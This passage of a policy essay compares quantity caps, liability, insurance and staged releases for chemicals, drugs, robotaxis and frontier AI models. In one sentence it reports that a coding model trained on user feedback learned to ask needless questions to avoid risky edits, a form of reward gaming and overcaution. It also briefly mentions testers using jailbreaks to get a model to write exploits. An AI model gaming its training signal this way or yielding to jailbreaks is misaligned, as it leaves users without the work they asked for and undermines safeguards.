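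Under this scheme, a company may grow to a thousand tonnes or more as long as it supplies the evidence, and the costly studies come when it has more sales to pay for them. Before running the longer animal studies required at the top two levels, it must send a proposal to the European Chemicals Agency, which checks whether the test is necessary. The company can usually keep selling in the meantime, with interim precautions, so exposure may grow before the results arrive.

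The US can be stricter about that order. US law requires no standard set of tests for a new chemical, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews each one before production begins. If the agency lacks the information to judge the risk, it can issue an order that lets the company start production but caps the total at a stated amount until it submits certain test results. The company knows which tests will lift the cap and can decide when its sales justify paying for them.

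The EPA also has an exemption for chemicals made in amounts of up to 10,000 kilograms a year. The EPA reviews these applications in 30 days instead of the usual 90, and the company has to keep to the uses and precautions in its application. The EU's second set of tests begins at the same amount.

The two systems count volume differently. REACH bases each company's data requirements on its own volume, so ten companies making nine tonnes each could put 90 tonnes on the market without any of them having to provide the 28-day study. Under the American exemption, the EPA has to consider the combined volume when a second company applies to make the same chemical. A cap on robotaxis or AI customers has the same weakness as REACH if it applies to each company separately and the harm depends on the total.

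Tonnage is also a rough measure of exposure. A tonne of a substance that stays inside sealed equipment reaches far fewer people than a tonne in shampoo, and REACH requires less data on some chemicals that factories use up under strict controls. It drops the volume test for the most worrying substances. Once the EU puts a substance on its authorisation list, companies generally need permission to use it in any quantity. In December 2024 the EPA similarly excluded PFAS from the low-volume exemption. PFAS are a family of chemicals that hardly break down, so even small amounts add up.

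### Liability and mandatory insurance

If companies had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have a reason to limit it themselves, and the regulator wouldn't need to guess the right number of units. Liability works much like a charge that adjusts automatically, because a company whose fleet crashes twice as often pays about twice as much. Liability is probably a better long-term instrument than a cap for additive harm that money can reasonably compensate, such as damaged cars and most injuries.

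Liability works badly for disasters that cause more damage than the company can pay for. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected payment is $2 million. Koh and Sanguanmoo make this point in response to proposals for liability. They show that limited payments after the event narrow the gap between what the developer and the regulator want but don't close it, so the case for a quota rests on the remaining gap.

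Mandatory insurance makes more money available. If the same developer had to carry $10 billion of cover, a fair premium would be at least $10 million a year. That is five times what the developer would expect to pay without insurance, but still a tenth of the expected harm. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company and demand precautions. American nuclear operators have to buy private cover and contribute to a shared pool, which together provide about $16 billion for an accident. The law limits their liability beyond that. California asks companies that test self-driving cars for proof that they can pay $5 million in damages, which is enough for most single crashes but not for a fault shared by a whole fleet.

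Insurers are as short of data as regulators, and they have none on disasters that have never happened. An insurer may charge so much that the product never launches, or so little that the premium has no effect on safety. A capped first stage could help because it limits the insurer's possible loss while the claims record builds up.

Victims also have to prove what harmed them. If the diabetes drug rosiglitazone raised the odds of a heart attack by 43 percent, it caused about 30 percent of the heart attacks among people taking it (0.43 ÷ 1.43). A court that requires each patient to show that the drug more likely than not caused their heart attack would reject every claim, and the company would pay nothing even if the drug had caused thousands of heart attacks.

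## What a quantity limit costs a developer

A cap can make a new vehicle look like a bad investment long before it limits sales, because a company decides years ahead whether to design the vehicle and build a factory for it. A developer can start out far below its cap, as Zoox did with 105 robotaxis when its exemption for 2,500 a year took effect.

### Fixed costs over few vehicles

If tooling and validation for a new robotaxi cost $500 million, they add $200,000 to the cost of each vehicle when a company builds its full allowance of 2,500 for one year, and $100,000 when it does so for two. Over 90,000 vehicles, the annual limit Congress has been considering, they add about $5,600. If each vehicle drives 250,000 miles in its life, these amounts come to about 80, 40 and 2 cents a mile.

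The assumed $500 million is realistic. When General Motors gave up the Origin, its shuttle without a steering wheel, it took a $583 million charge for restructuring and writing off the vehicle's assets, according to IoT World Today's *GM Pulls Plug on Cruise Origin Self-Driving Taxi*.

Published figures for what a robotaxi costs to build are patchy. The blog Live in the Future puts a Zoox at $200,000 to $300,000, a guess based on other electric vehicles made in small numbers. The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* reports that Waymo's purpose-built Ojai costs roughly $75,000 less than the converted Jaguar it replaces. If a new design saves that much per vehicle, a company needs to build about 6,700 vehicles to recover $500 million, but the exemption allows only 5,000 over two years. The break-even number is probably higher, because some of Waymo's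 saving comes from using 42 percent fewer sensors, and a company could make the same change on an ordinary car.

Once a company has made its upfront investment, it should still sell every vehicle the cap allows, as long as each earns more than it costs to build and run. The cap hurts the company by making its next project less worthwhile and leaving existing factories underused. At 2,500 vehicles a year, Zoox's California plant would make a quarter of the 10,000 that its owner, Amazon, eventually hopes to produce there, according to Funk (2026), in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*.

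Training an AI model is a fixed cost too. A leading model's training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. A $500 million run comes to $25 million per customer with 20 customers and $500 with a million. The total cost of answering requests is mostly chip time and electricity, so it falls when a developer has fewer customers, and the developer can use the idle chips for its other models. Very light traffic wastes some capacity, since chips are most efficient when they process many requests together, but this waste costs little compared with training.

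### What two weeks or three months of delay takes away

A drug patent lasts 20 years from filing, and testing takes up many of those years. If 12 years remain when sales begin, a two-week delay removes about 0.3 percent of the selling time and a three-month delay about 2 percent. The delay effectively cuts time from the end of the selling period, when sales may be near their peak, so the share of revenue lost can be somewhat larger.

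For years the drug industry estimated that each day of delay in launching a drug cost $4–5 million in lost sales. *Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development* (Smith, DiMasi and Getz, 2025) traces that figure to the bestselling drugs of the early 1990s. From the sales of 645 drugs launched since 2000, it estimates the loss at about $800,000 a day, plus $40,000 a day if a clinical trial is still running. A three-month delay would cost around $73 million in sales.

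Companies also pay directly for faster regulatory review. The FDA gives some developers of drugs for rare childhood diseases a voucher for a faster review of another drug, and they may sell it. With a voucher, the FDA typically decides in 6–8 months instead of 10–12, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists. Fierce Pharma's *Rocket sells priority review voucher for $180M after Kresladi gene therapy approval* lists three sales in 2026 at $180 million to $205 million. If a voucher saves about four months, buyers paid $1.5 million to $1.7 million per day saved, roughly twice the estimate by Smith and colleagues. The buyers presumably have unusually valuable drugs, and fears that the programme would end had raised prices from around $100 million.

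AI models age much faster. Zhang and colleagues followed sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to most companies' models and switch between them easily. A leading model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period and falls by 96 percent in a year. The model itself hasn't changed, but rivals have released better ones. If they keep to their schedule while a developer waits, the delayed model enters the market with part of its useful life already gone. With the share shrinking by 0.070 log points a week, a delay of w weeks removes

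1 − e^(−0.070w)

of everything the model would have earned in a market of constant size. The market is growing quickly, though, so a model's revenue in dollars falls much more slowly than its share. On OpenRouter, the typical leading model still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less than at the start. Measured against the slower growth of the largest developers' revenue, the fall would be 67 to 78 percent. The table covers this range, assuming that developers retire a model after 16 months, as they typically do.

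| Product | Revenue as the product ages | Lost to a two-week delay | Lost to a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine with 12 years of patent left | Steady | 0.3% | 2% |
| AI model | Steady | 3% | 19% |
| AI model | Falls 73% a year | 6% | 34% |
| AI model | Falls as fast as its market share | 13% | 60% |

Even under the mildest assumption, a delay is proportionally about nine times as costly for the model as for the medicine. The gap is wider in dollars. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day. If a restricted model would have added a tenth to that, a two-week delay would cost about $256 million and a three-month delay about $1.7 billion.

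These are probably upper estimates for a company with other models on sale. Some customers keep buying the old model while they wait, so part of the new one's revenue would only have replaced the old one's. OpenRouter's customers also switch models unusually readily, while large companies that have built a model into their systems tend to move more slowly. Even on OpenRouter, how fast a model's share declines depends on the task. A leading model loses half its share of programming use in nine weeks, but its share of translation doesn't decline.

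A late launch may also lose the customers most likely to stay. *State of AI* (2026), another analysis of OpenRouter data, found that Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each kept about 40 percent of one early group of users into the fifth month, a substantially larger share than they kept of later groups. The paper suggests that these early users had a problem no earlier model could solve and built their systems around the first one that could. That is plausible, but people who try a model as soon as it launches may instead be heavier users who would have stayed anyway.

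### Fewer users to learn from

Developers use customers' behaviour to improve a product as well as to check its safety. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for a tool at the Chinese company Tencent that suggests code while programmers type. The system records the code the programmer finally leaves where the suggestion appeared. A second model trims that code to the length of a useful suggestion, automatic checks remove bad examples, and the tool then trains on the rest. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent.

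Tencent's main training set had 50,000 examples. Its tool had more than 10,000 daily users, who averaged 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million a day in total. If one request in 50 yielded a usable example (an invented rate), those users would supply the whole set in a day, while 100 users would need about three months. A tight cap could therefore greatly slow this kind of learning, although 20 large companies might have more than enough programmers between them to supply the examples. Much of Tencent's gain also came from selecting examples better, but in a separate test with 30,000 to 200,000 examples, quality still rose with quantity.

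The coding company Cursor reports smaller gains. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe retraining a model on users' reactions as often as every five hours, with billions of tokens in each round. Users kept 2.28 percent more of its edits and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also learned to ask needless questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. For Cursor's code-suggestion tool, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that similar training led to a 28 percent higher acceptance rate with 21 percent fewer suggestions. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (1.28 × 0.79 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to ignore. That improvement is useful, but losing it for two weeks would be a modest loss.

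With self-driving cars, a developer limited to a small fleet mostly loses experience with rare situations. By August 2026 Zoox's robotaxis had driven more than 3 million miles, according to Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026). Over that distance, Zoox would have had a 26 percent chance of encountering at least one instance of an event that happens once in 10 million miles. Waymo, which had driven 271 million miles, would have encountered it about 27 times. The 2,500-vehicle cap did not cause that gap, but a company held to a small fleet would have trouble closing it.

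### The price of not knowing when a cap will end

Consider a company deciding whether to spend $400 million on a factory. The factory will be worth $1 billion if the regulator raises the cap and $100 million if it doesn't, and the odds are even. If the company has to build without knowing, its expected profit is

0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 100 − 400 = $150 million

Now suppose the regulator has promised a final decision in a year. The company can wait and build only if the cap rises, which makes the project worth 0.5 × (1,000 − 400) = $300 million in a year, or about $273 million today at a 10 percent discount rate. The promised date adds $123 million to the project's value without changing the odds of a higher cap. If the regulator also publishes the safety results it wants, and the company can raise those odds to 80 percent by working toward them, the project is worth about $436 million today.

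Under pure discretion, a developer may wait without getting a final decision, since officials can postpone or reverse it. Driverless trucks are a small-scale example. An old rule requires a human driver to put out warning triangles after a breakdown, but companies can get waivers to use lights on the cab instead. Brown (2026) reports in *2026 Is an Inflection Point for Autonomy, If Policy Keeps Pace* that companies must renew these waivers every 90 days, which makes long-term planning difficult.

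GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, gave uncertainty as a reason for dropping the Origin. *GM-owned Cruise has lost interest in cars without steering wheels* (Mathews, 2024) reports that the company believed deploying it would require new legislation, and that Barra told investors, "we thought it was better to get rid of that risk." GM switched to the Chevrolet Bolt, which also cost less per vehicle. GM's robotaxi business was still recovering from the San Francisco crash, so the cap was at most part of the reason for the switch.

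FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) gives one detailed estimate of how an unexpected restriction affected an AI company's prospects. It compares forecasts of Anthropic's market value 90 days after its shares began trading.

| Forecast | Median | Low end of the 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Before the June order | $1.05 trillion | $750 billion |
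| While the order was in force | $1.09 trillion | $627 billion |
| After the government lifted it | About $1.1 trillion | About $720 billion |

The order hardly affected the middle of the forecast, which rose slightly. FutureSearch attributes the rise to the high price investors had just paid for SpaceX. The bad outcomes got worse, but mostly recovered when the order ended. This is one forecaster's judgement rather than a market price, but the pattern makes sense for a company whose other models stayed on sale. In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that similar restrictions could recur and harm its reputation with customers, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

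An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) expected a "chilling effect" in which OpenAI would hesitate to release its next model for fear of a similar order. OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 preview ten days later, so any hesitation was brief.

### One company's limit and everyone's limit

When a model loses share on OpenRouter, rivals' newer models take about four fifths of it, and price cuts account for almost none. Suppose a developer's main model earns 30 percent of the market's revenue. If a regulator delays only that developer's next model by twelve weeks, the old model's share falls to about 15 percent, and most of the lost share goes to competitors. If the regulator delays every developer's next model by twelve weeks, customers have no newer models to switch to, and shares should stay roughly where they were. All the developers still lose the extra sales that better models would have brought.

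That works only if the limit covers every company customers could switch to. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that by July 2026, closed models (those with private weights) from the four leading US developers handled only 23 percent of OpenRouter's traffic. About a year earlier, closed models from all companies had handled roughly 80 percent. Usage of the American developers' models was still growing, and traffic is a poor guide to revenue because open models are much cheaper. Still, a limit on American companies alone would leave customers with plenty of alternatives.

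It is less clear how quickly they would leave. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that only 35.8 percent of the applications on OpenRouter used two or more models in the latest month it covered. An application that relies on one model can switch to another, but somebody has to test the replacement first, which may not seem worthwhile if the restriction will probably end in two weeks.

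In robotaxis, the federal cap applies to Zoox but not to Waymo, its largest competitor. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo imports more than 3,200 Zeekr-built Ojai robo-taxis* counts more than 2,600 shipments in 2026, already above the 2,500 vehicles Zoox may sell in a year. Waymo could pay a 102.5 percent tariff, which more than doubled the price of each car, and keep growing, but Zoox can't pay to exceed its cap. Still, a capped exemption is better than none. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) treats the exemption as an advantage for Zoox, since other companies that want to leave out the steering wheel may have to go through the same process.

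### Customers, small firms and protected incumbents

A limit also disadvantages customers outside the approved group. According to Quartz, Altman said GPT-5.6 Sol was 54 percent more token-efficient at coding tasks. If that means 54 percent more work per token, the same job takes about 35 percent fewer tokens, and the companies in the preview had that saving thirteen days before their competitors. Few businesses would fail because of a thirteen-day delay, but months without Mythos 5 could matter much more to a hospital or a small software company that wants to find its security holes before attackers do. Such organisations are also less likely than a large company to be on an approved list.

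Restrictions also create work for customers. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. The analyst in Fortune thought foreign customers might gradually switch to suppliers in their own countries instead.

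The fixed cost of getting permission hurts small developers most. If the tests, lawyers and staff in Washington cost $10 million, a company with annual sales of $40 million would spend a quarter of its revenue on them. Anthropic takes in $10 million about every 80 minutes at its third-quarter rate.

A quantity limit may benefit incumbents if it caps the total across all companies. The failed Washington, D.C., bill would have allowed 200 robotaxis per operator and 800 in the city, so the first four companies to fill their quotas would have shut out a fifth. New York has long limited the number of its taxi permits, called medallions, and by 2014 some sold for more than $1 million each, which gave their owners a strong financial reason to oppose new ones. A limit per company with no overall total favors smaller competitors instead. If the 2,500-a-year limit had covered every robotaxi, with or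 without a steering wheel, it would have restrained Waymo in 2026 and left Zoox, with its 105 cars, free to catch up.

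## Why developers object to some limits and accept others

In April 2026 OpenAI chose to offer GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, only to a select group of approved users, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access* (2026). Eight weeks later it objected when the government asked for a similar limit on GPT-5.6. Developers don't oppose every small release, so something besides the size of the group must matter to them.

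### OpenAI and the choice of customers

OpenAI publicly objected to the GPT-5.6 preview on the grounds that government-controlled access keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. Altman objected more narrowly, writing on X that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers", as quoted in The Washington Post's *OpenAI says the U.S. government will vet users*. He also wrote that a required preview period for extended red-teaming "is not a bad idea", according to SmarterX's *The U.S. Government Now Controls Who Gets GPT-5.6 Access*.

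The government played a limited role in picking customers. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, describe a process in which OpenAI shared names and officials gave feedback. A White House official told The Washington Post that the administration had approved OpenAI's list except for a handful of entities outside the United States. But officials also capped the total at around 20 customers, which excluded far more than their vetoes did.

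The argument about defenders is partly right. Twenty companies are a tiny share of the organisations that protect computer networks, and OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. If OpenAI is right, a delay hurts defenders more than attackers. But it based that judgement partly on tests in which the model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers without producing a complete working attack, and British testers later used jailbreaks to get the model to write exploits. Defenders could also keep using GPT-5.5 during the thirteen-day preview, so most probably lost little.

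The public may have benefited from the wait. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during its talks with officials, though he did not say what they were.

OpenAI also gave a reason of its own for a phased release, saying in its announcement that tests can't capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools. Yet Altman wrote that the company had been planning an open-access launch. The two statements are consistent only if OpenAI meant a much looser kind of phasing, such as its usual access tiers.

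### Anthropic and the power to block a release

Anthropic accepted more government power in principle than OpenAI did. Responding to the June directive, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had given only verbal evidence.

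At least one outside specialist agreed that the evidence was weak. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook's parent company, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026). Stamos has some stake because he now works for an AI security company, but his finding matches Anthropic's own tests.

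The criticism of the process had wider support. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the new policy opaque, though he had already announced that he was joining OpenAI. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that officials were deciding company by company without a law or a process.

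The directive also cut off defenders. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s government chaperone* reports that the National Security Agency was testing Mythos when it lost access. A legal startup sued the government, claiming that losing Fable did "existential" harm to its business.

Anthropic's most sweeping claim was that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. That follows if every company's safeguards can be bypassed in some narrow way, as Anthropic believes. But the government did not apply that standard to GPT-5.6, so Anthropic had a better case that the government was inconsistent than that releases would halt across the industry.

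eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* was unsympathetic and remarked that Anthropic "kinda asked for this" by calling for regulation. That seems unfair. People who want courts to be able to send criminals to prison may still object to going there without a trial. However, it costs a company nothing to support a law that doesn't exist, and a testing regime would burden Anthropic's smaller rivals more than Anthropic. A better sign of sincerity is the company's decision to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic says this has real costs with customers.

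### What the vehicle industry asks Congress for

Brown reports that Ariel Wolf, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving vehicles, said of the 2,500-vehicle exemption, "It does not work to scale an industry." He is probably right about purpose-built vehicles, because a new design needs a long production run to recover its costs. It would be harder to argue that 2,500 vehicles are too few to learn from, since a fleet of that size would soon reveal a doubled rate of injury crashes. Measuring the death rate would take years, but a company that cited this to justify a larger fleet would be admitting that the rate was still unknown.

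Members of Congress have proposed several higher limits. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that Bob Latta, a Republican, proposed raising the limit to 100,000 vehicles within four years, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, proposed 80,000 over eight. The two then worked together on the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which would allow 90,000. A House panel advanced that bill 12 to 11 in February. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Dingell had withdrawn her sponsorship and voted against it amid concerns about data and about overriding state law.

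The industry's trade associations support the bill, but their 2026 testimony doesn't mention the 2,500 limit. *Written Testimony of Hilary Cain* (2026), given on behalf of nearly all the major carmakers, asks for a national framework predictable enough for companies to sell self-driving vehicles "safely at scale". Jeff Farrah heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose members include Waymo and Zoox. In *Testimony of Jeff Farrah* (2026), he asks Congress to make clear that requirements for manual controls don't apply to vehicles built only for automated driving. He also wants developers to be allowed to carry passengers and freight commercially under an existing exception for test vehicles.

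The test exception doesn't limit the number of cars. Either change could let companies put many cars without pedals on the road with no exemption, which would help them more than a higher cap. The association's membership may also help explain why it said nothing about the size of the cap, since a higher cap would mainly help competitors of Waymo, which doesn't need an exemption.

Farrah describes road safety as the industry's primary goal. Some of his evidence is strong, including Waymo's crash record, but he also cites a study which found that replacing 1.3 percent of California's drivers with self-driving vehicles could have prevented 411 deaths between 2020 and 2022. That estimate can be right only if the vehicles replaced unusually dangerous drivers. About 13,000 people died on the state's roads in those years, and an average 1.3 percent of drivers would account for only about 170 of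 those deaths.

Companies argue for speed, and people who cannot drive have their own reasons to want robotaxis soon. United for Autonomy (2026), a coalition that includes organisations of blind people as well as trade groups, wrote to Congress in support of the bill.

### How safety groups, unions and insurers reply

The Center for Auto Safety (2026) told a House subcommittee that some of the bills before it would make roads safer, but called others "anti-consumer gifts to industry", saying they would weaken federal safety powers and eliminate state and local laws that protect road users. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected to relying on a federally funded consortium to develop performance standards and, according to the Eno Center for Transportation, said the consortium's work should not replace binding federal rules.

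These groups have found a weakness in the industry's offer. Farrah proposes that each manufacturer write a safety case and provide it on request. A regulator who gave up a cap in exchange for a safety case would need enough expert staff to check it, or would have to trust the company's claims.

The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued California's DMV and other state agencies in the summer of 2026, alleging that the DMV did not properly analyse the economic and human costs of allowing driverless trucks. The union has also raised safety concerns, including about how self-driving vehicles behave in emergencies. Its members could lose their jobs, so a limit that never rises would suit them even if the trucks proved safe. Farrah responds by citing a federally funded study in which most scenarios led to no layoffs of existing truckers.

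Insurers have supplied evidence useful to both sides. Their research body, IIHS, confirmed Waymo's good record but had no mileage data to judge Zoox by.

### Six explanations and what they predict

A company's behaviour is better evidence of its motives than its public arguments or lobbying disclosures, provided the possible explanations predict different behaviour. Companies choose public arguments that they expect to persuade people, and lobbying disclosures list the bill and the money spent but not the reason, so neither reveals a motive directly.

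| Explanation | The developer should resist | The developer should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Lost profit | Limits that cost more than they bring in, and taxes too | Limits that open a closed market or cost little |
| Loss of control | Limits in which officials choose the dates or customers, even cheap ones | Equally tight limits of its own design, and taxes that leave the numbers to it |
| Unclear exit rules | Limits that officials can extend or change at will | Strict limits with a published test and a deadline |
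| Foreign rivals | Limits that bind it but not its competitors abroad | Limits that bind everyone in the market |
| Fear of the data | Duties to report, with or without a cap | A small cap with few reports |
| Belief that delay costs lives | Limits on any product with a good safety record, including a rival's | Limits on unproven products, including its own |

### Limits that developers seek out

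Zoox gave NHTSA a great deal of control over its fleet in exchange for the right to charge for rides. If keeping that control had mattered more to Zoox than revenue, it might have put its software in ordinary cars instead.

A robotaxi bill in Washington, D.C., also helps show whether companies resist caps because they lose profit or because they lose control. The bill combined vehicle caps with a tax on each mile driven. A tax leaves a company free to choose the size of its fleet, so a company that cared mainly about control should have preferred the tax to the caps. Eno reports that industry witnesses generally supported the bill but warned that both measures could hold the business back. Their concern about both fits the lost-profit explanation better. It also shows that a limit may meet resistance even when it is written into law for everyone to read.

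Drug makers seek conditional approval even though it obliges them to produce more data, which suggests that companies don't always avoid producing data. Their incentives change once sales begin, because a bad result can then end an existing business. Fear of such a result may therefore explain why some confirmatory trials are late, although difficulty recruiting patients can also delay them.

### CrowdStrike's gradual updates

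On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages. The faulty file was a different kind of update, one that helps Falcon recognise new forms of attack, and the company sent these files to all customers at once. It had a sensible reason, since customers who wait for an update remain exposed to the attack it is meant to stop. After the failure, CrowdStrike began sending these files to a small group of machines first and gave customers more control over when to install them.

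If the faulty update had gone to 1 percent of the affected machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed. The crashes came almost immediately, so even a short pause would have revealed the problem. A small first stage works very well against faults that are common, quick to appear and impossible to overlook.

CrowdStrike adopted a limit once the cost of a failure was obvious, despite its belief that delay endangers customers. Delta Air Lines alone put its losses at about $500 million and sued. The new stages also lose CrowdStrike few if any sales and remain under its own control, so a concern for either profit or control could explain why it accepted them. The timing better supports the profit explanation, because the company had the same control before the failure but did not stage these files.

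### Limits that AI companies set themselves

Control looks more important in AI, but lost profit could also explain why OpenAI accepted limits on its cyber models and objected to the one the government requested. Before GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI had released GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security teams, according to The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. Both were specialised models, and OpenAI could keep selling its general ones. The government's request held back its new flagship, which was bound to cost the company more.

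Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is harder to explain by immediate profit. Anthropic kept the model from the general public for about two months, far longer than the thirteen days OpenAI objected to. It may have thought that a disaster, a lawsuit or a government ban would cost more than the lost sales. But if profit includes every future cost a company might fear, it can explain almost any decision.

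OpenAI may have complied because it wanted a wide release soon. The Information reports that Altman told staff the limited preview was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible. He had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so thirteen days with 20 customers may have seemed a minor restriction compared with a ban.

### Scarce computing power

Some limits that look like safety measures may actually exist to ration computing power. OpenAI was open about this when it said that only a limited number of customers would at first have a very fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which runs on hardware from the chip company Cerebras, while it expanded capacity. Anthropic probably had the same reason for its temporary usage limit on Fable 5.

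A chip shortage doesn't explain the main GPT-5.6 preview. Altman said OpenAI had planned an open launch, and the company could hardly have found enough chips for all its users in the thirteen days before it opened the model to them. A shortage also doesn't explain why Anthropic kept Mythos 5 restricted while Fable 5 was on general sale, since running the same underlying model with fewer safeguards would not have required many more chips.

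The evidence on Mythos Preview is less clear. Anthropic could have added a lot of capacity in the two months before it released Fable 5. Scarce computing power may have made its decision easier, but a company that is only short of chips can raise its prices or limit each customer's use. It doesn't need to choose customers for their role in defending critical infrastructure, as Anthropic did.

### Restriction as advertising

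A company that calls its model too dangerous to sell also tells customers and investors how powerful the model is. David Sacks, the investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington, described Mythos as a cyber weapon and got everyone worried. Sacks added that there was "some truth to it". OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock market listings at the time, so they had reason to want attention.

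Officials grew more concerned after Anthropic described what Mythos could do, and in June the government forced the company to withdraw two models. If the warning was advertising, it hurt Anthropic's business. Tech Brew points out that investors are unlikely to welcome a government that can pull or delay a company's main products. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has spoken out against fear-driven messages about AI, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He told foreign ministers that being left behind would be the worst outcome. Huang wants to sell chips, and he presumably thinks fear reduces sales.

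Marketing may still have been one motive, since Anthropic may not have foreseen the government's reaction, and a restricted release can be both good publicity and a sensible precaution. But marketing alone would not explain why the limits applied mainly to models with strong hacking abilities, or why Anthropic still withheld the version with fewer safeguards from the public after Fable 5 went on sale.

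### Which explanations survive

Lost profit best explains which limits developers object to, as long as profit under the limit is compared with what it would be without the limit. Companies welcomed the Zoox exemption and conditional approval, which let them sell sooner, but objected to the GPT-5.6 preview, which delayed an open launch.

Loss of control probably matters in AI too, since Altman accepted a required preview but not the government choosing customers. It explains less about vehicles, given what Zoox agreed to. Even in AI, control is hard to separate from profit because a company that designs its own limit will usually choose one it can afford.

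Developers also seem to have a real grievance about unclear exit rules. OpenAI wanted a repeatable process, and Anthropic wanted a statutory one. Carrier Management reported that John Bozzella, who heads the carmakers' association, told Congress in 2025 that the industry "needs a functioning and effective auto safety regulator". A White House official told Axios that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", which left OpenAI with no published test to meet. Anthropic had a further reason to distrust official discretion, as it was already suing over the government's treatment of it after the Pentagon labelled it a national security risk for raising concerns about the use of AI in war. This explanation has not been properly tested, because none of these companies has yet faced a strict cap with a clear exit rule.

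Foreign competition is a more convincing objection for AI than for cars. Customers can switch to a Chinese AI model in an afternoon, and Axios describes American developers as racing against increasingly capable Chinese open models. Farrah and Cain both warn Congress about China, but US rules issued in January 2025 bar driving software from companies linked to China, starting with model year 2027. American safety standards don't apply to vehicles built only for export, so the cap doesn't directly limit sales in Dubai or Singapore, where Chinese robotaxi companies plan to expand. A small home market could still raise an American company's costs. China also froze its own fleets for about three months in 2026, which weakens the claim that only the United States holds its companies back.

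Developers' fear of the data doesn't explain their opposition to caps well, because a small fleet produces little data. It may better explain the industry's position on reporting. Farrah supports a national database of incidents, but he wants a minimum damage threshold and strict confidentiality for business information, and his proposal doesn't mention mileage. The threshold is reasonable because human drivers leave so many minor crashes unreported. It is harder to justify leaving out mileage, which Waymo already publishes. Waymo has a good safety record, and companies that don't publish their mileage invite suspicion that their records are worse.

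Developers may well sincerely believe that delay leads to more deaths, and for robotaxis as safe as Waymo's they are probably right. But this belief almost always favours the same policy as profit, so a company's conduct rarely shows which one motivates it. A company would give better evidence of sincerity by supporting a higher cap for a safer rival while accepting a lower one for itself, but no developer appears to have done so.

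A regulator could learn more about these motives by offering an AI company a choice. The company could release a model to 20 approved customers and wait for officials to lift the limit, probably in two weeks, or it could accept a fixed 30-day preview with published tests and customers it chose itself. If it took the 30 days, it would evidently value control and clear rules more than two weeks of sales.
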